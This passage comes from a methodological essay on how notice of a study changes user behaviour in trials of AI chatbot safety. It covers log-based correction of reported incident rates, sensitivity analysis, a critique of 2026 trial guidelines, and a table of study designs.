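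A run-in on the old version also can't remove excitement about the new one, which starts only when the new version arrives. Researchers need to account for that excitement by measuring for long enough after the switch to compare the early weeks with the later ones. If the new version really is safer, the run-in delays people's access to it.

### Checking reports against logs

When people report their own behaviour, researchers can compare the reports with a record of what they did. The record should start before the announcement, so that researchers can distinguish a change in reporting from a change in behaviour. If reports of harm rise after the announcement but the recorded harm stays the same, people are reporting a larger share of it. If the recorded harm also changes, so has their behaviour. The electronic hand-hygiene counters in São Paulo allowed a similar check because they ran both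 with and without human observers present.

The check can also show that one group's reports are less accurate than the other's. The World Bank article mentions a trial of cash payments for schooling in which families over-reported attendance, more so in the control group than in the group receiving money. In a trial of business grants, by contrast, the firms that received grants exaggerated how many people they employed. Researchers relying on the reports alone would have misjudged the effect in both trials, and they could not have known the direction of the error without a second measure.

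A company with a good enough log can correct the reported incident rate. In the earlier example, users reported 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions without notice and 18 with it. If reviewers establish that users report 30% of real incidents without notice and 60% with it, the true rates per 10,000 sessions are 12 / 0.3 = 40 without notice and 18 / 0.6 = 30 with it.

Estimating those percentages requires reading many conversations. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random conversations will find only about 40 incidents. If users reported 12 of them, the estimated share reported is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 44%. Software can pick out likely incidents for the reviewer, but the company then has to check how many the software misses.

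This method assumes that the notice does not change how much of users' chatbot use the log captures. If users take their most dangerous questions to another chatbot, the log and the reports will agree, but both will give counts that are too low.

### How much reactivity would reverse the decision

Many companies will have run an open trial in which everyone received the notice, leaving no comparison group. They can still work out how strong the reaction to the notice would have to be to change their decision. Suppose such a trial found 50 incidents per 10,000 sessions with the old version and 25 with the new one. The company wants to know whether the new version is safer and whether its rate is below the limit of 30.

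The new version would lose its advantage only if notice prevented 25 more incidents with it than with the old version. With 22,600 sessions per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between versions runs from about −36 to −14, so allowing for chance lowers that threshold to about 14. In the four-group example, notice prevented 5 more incidents with the new version than with the old one, so the choice between versions is fairly safe.

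The company should not launch the new version on this evidence, even though the trial gives it good reason to prefer that version. The new version's rate without notice would be above the limit if notice prevented more than 5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, and in the four-group example notice prevented 15. Even with no allowance for reactivity, the confidence interval for the new version's rate, from 18.5 to 31.5, includes the limit.

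The calculation needs no extra users, but it depends on how large a reaction is plausible. A company that wants to launch can always argue for a small one, so it should choose the range of plausible reactions before it sees the results, and base it on earlier trials of similar systems where they exist. The opposite-signals method can supply a range for demand effects. Hnilo's separability tests are meant to give an upper limit on the bias from how researchers assign people, but the tests depend on the doubtful assumptions discussed earlier.

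### The May 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI and compare them with people without it. Several concern what people know about the trial. Researchers should identify and address Hawthorne effects, novelty effects and differences in motivation. They should report who knew which group each participant was in, and say so plainly when they could not hide the AI. They should collect baseline data before people learn their group, and record harms with the same instruments in both groups. Participants should know that an AI is involved and that the researchers log their interactions. Any deception requires a debriefing and an ethics board's approval.

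None of the guidelines calls for a design that measures reactivity, such as withholding specific notice from a random group, varying the first questionnaire, or signalling to different groups that the researchers want opposite results. Researchers could therefore "address" a Hawthorne effect by mentioning it in a paragraph on limitations. The long list of sensitivity checks covers learning, task order and changes to the AI during the study, but not the effect of knowing about the study. An appendix warns that excitement about a new tool may fade after a short trial ends, which is the closest the guidelines come to arguing for a run-in or a longer follow-up.

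Some of the advice could increase reactivity. The guidelines recommend browser extensions, screen recordings, keyboard logs and attention checks to establish whether people used the AI as intended. Using the same tools in both groups protects the comparison if separability holds, but people who know software is recording their screen may not behave as they would at work.

The guidelines' advice on sample size also understates the sample needed for rare harms. According to the guidelines, testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. That is right when the interaction is as large as the main effect, but in the four-group example the interaction is much smaller, so the factor is 24. The guidelines' preferred significance threshold for new findings, 0.005, would raise the requirement from 546,000 sessions per group to about 927,000. They do allow a looser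 threshold for large trials registered in advance.

French and colleagues suggest adding small randomised studies of the measurement's effects to existing trials and later combining their results. This takes fewer resources, and the guidelines could adopt it. A company that constantly tests new versions could study notices this way. Twenty-five trials with 22,600 sessions in each of the four groups would provide 565,000 per group, enough to detect the interaction in the example. Combining the results works only if the notice has a similar effect in each trial, which is more likely for a series of small updates than for a mixture of tutors, diagnostic tools and companions.

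### Matching the design to the evidence

| Safety evidence wanted | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate in ordinary use | General notice with unannounced dates | Leaves the effect of the general notice unmeasured |
| Incident rate from a trial that has to be open | Staggered announcement, or a run-in | News spreads between sites, and some reactions don't fade |
| Incident rate based on people's reports | Check against logs | Logs miss harm that happens elsewhere |
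| Comparison of versions on a common proxy | Four groups, crossing version with notice | The proxy may react more than the harm does |
| Comparison of versions on a rare harm | Equal notice for both groups, with a sensitivity analysis | Someone has to judge what size of reaction is plausible |
| Comparison based on questionnaires | Solomon four-group design | Needs large groups and doesn't measure the effect of notice |
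| Comparison based on ratings or flags | Signals of opposite wishes | Covers only demand effects |
| Effect of offering a new tool or safeguard | Consent after the random draw, or a trial within a cohort | Only the people who get the offer know about the trial |
| New kinds of failure | General notice with unannounced dates, plus a separate group of informed users who report problems | The reports don't give a reliable rate |
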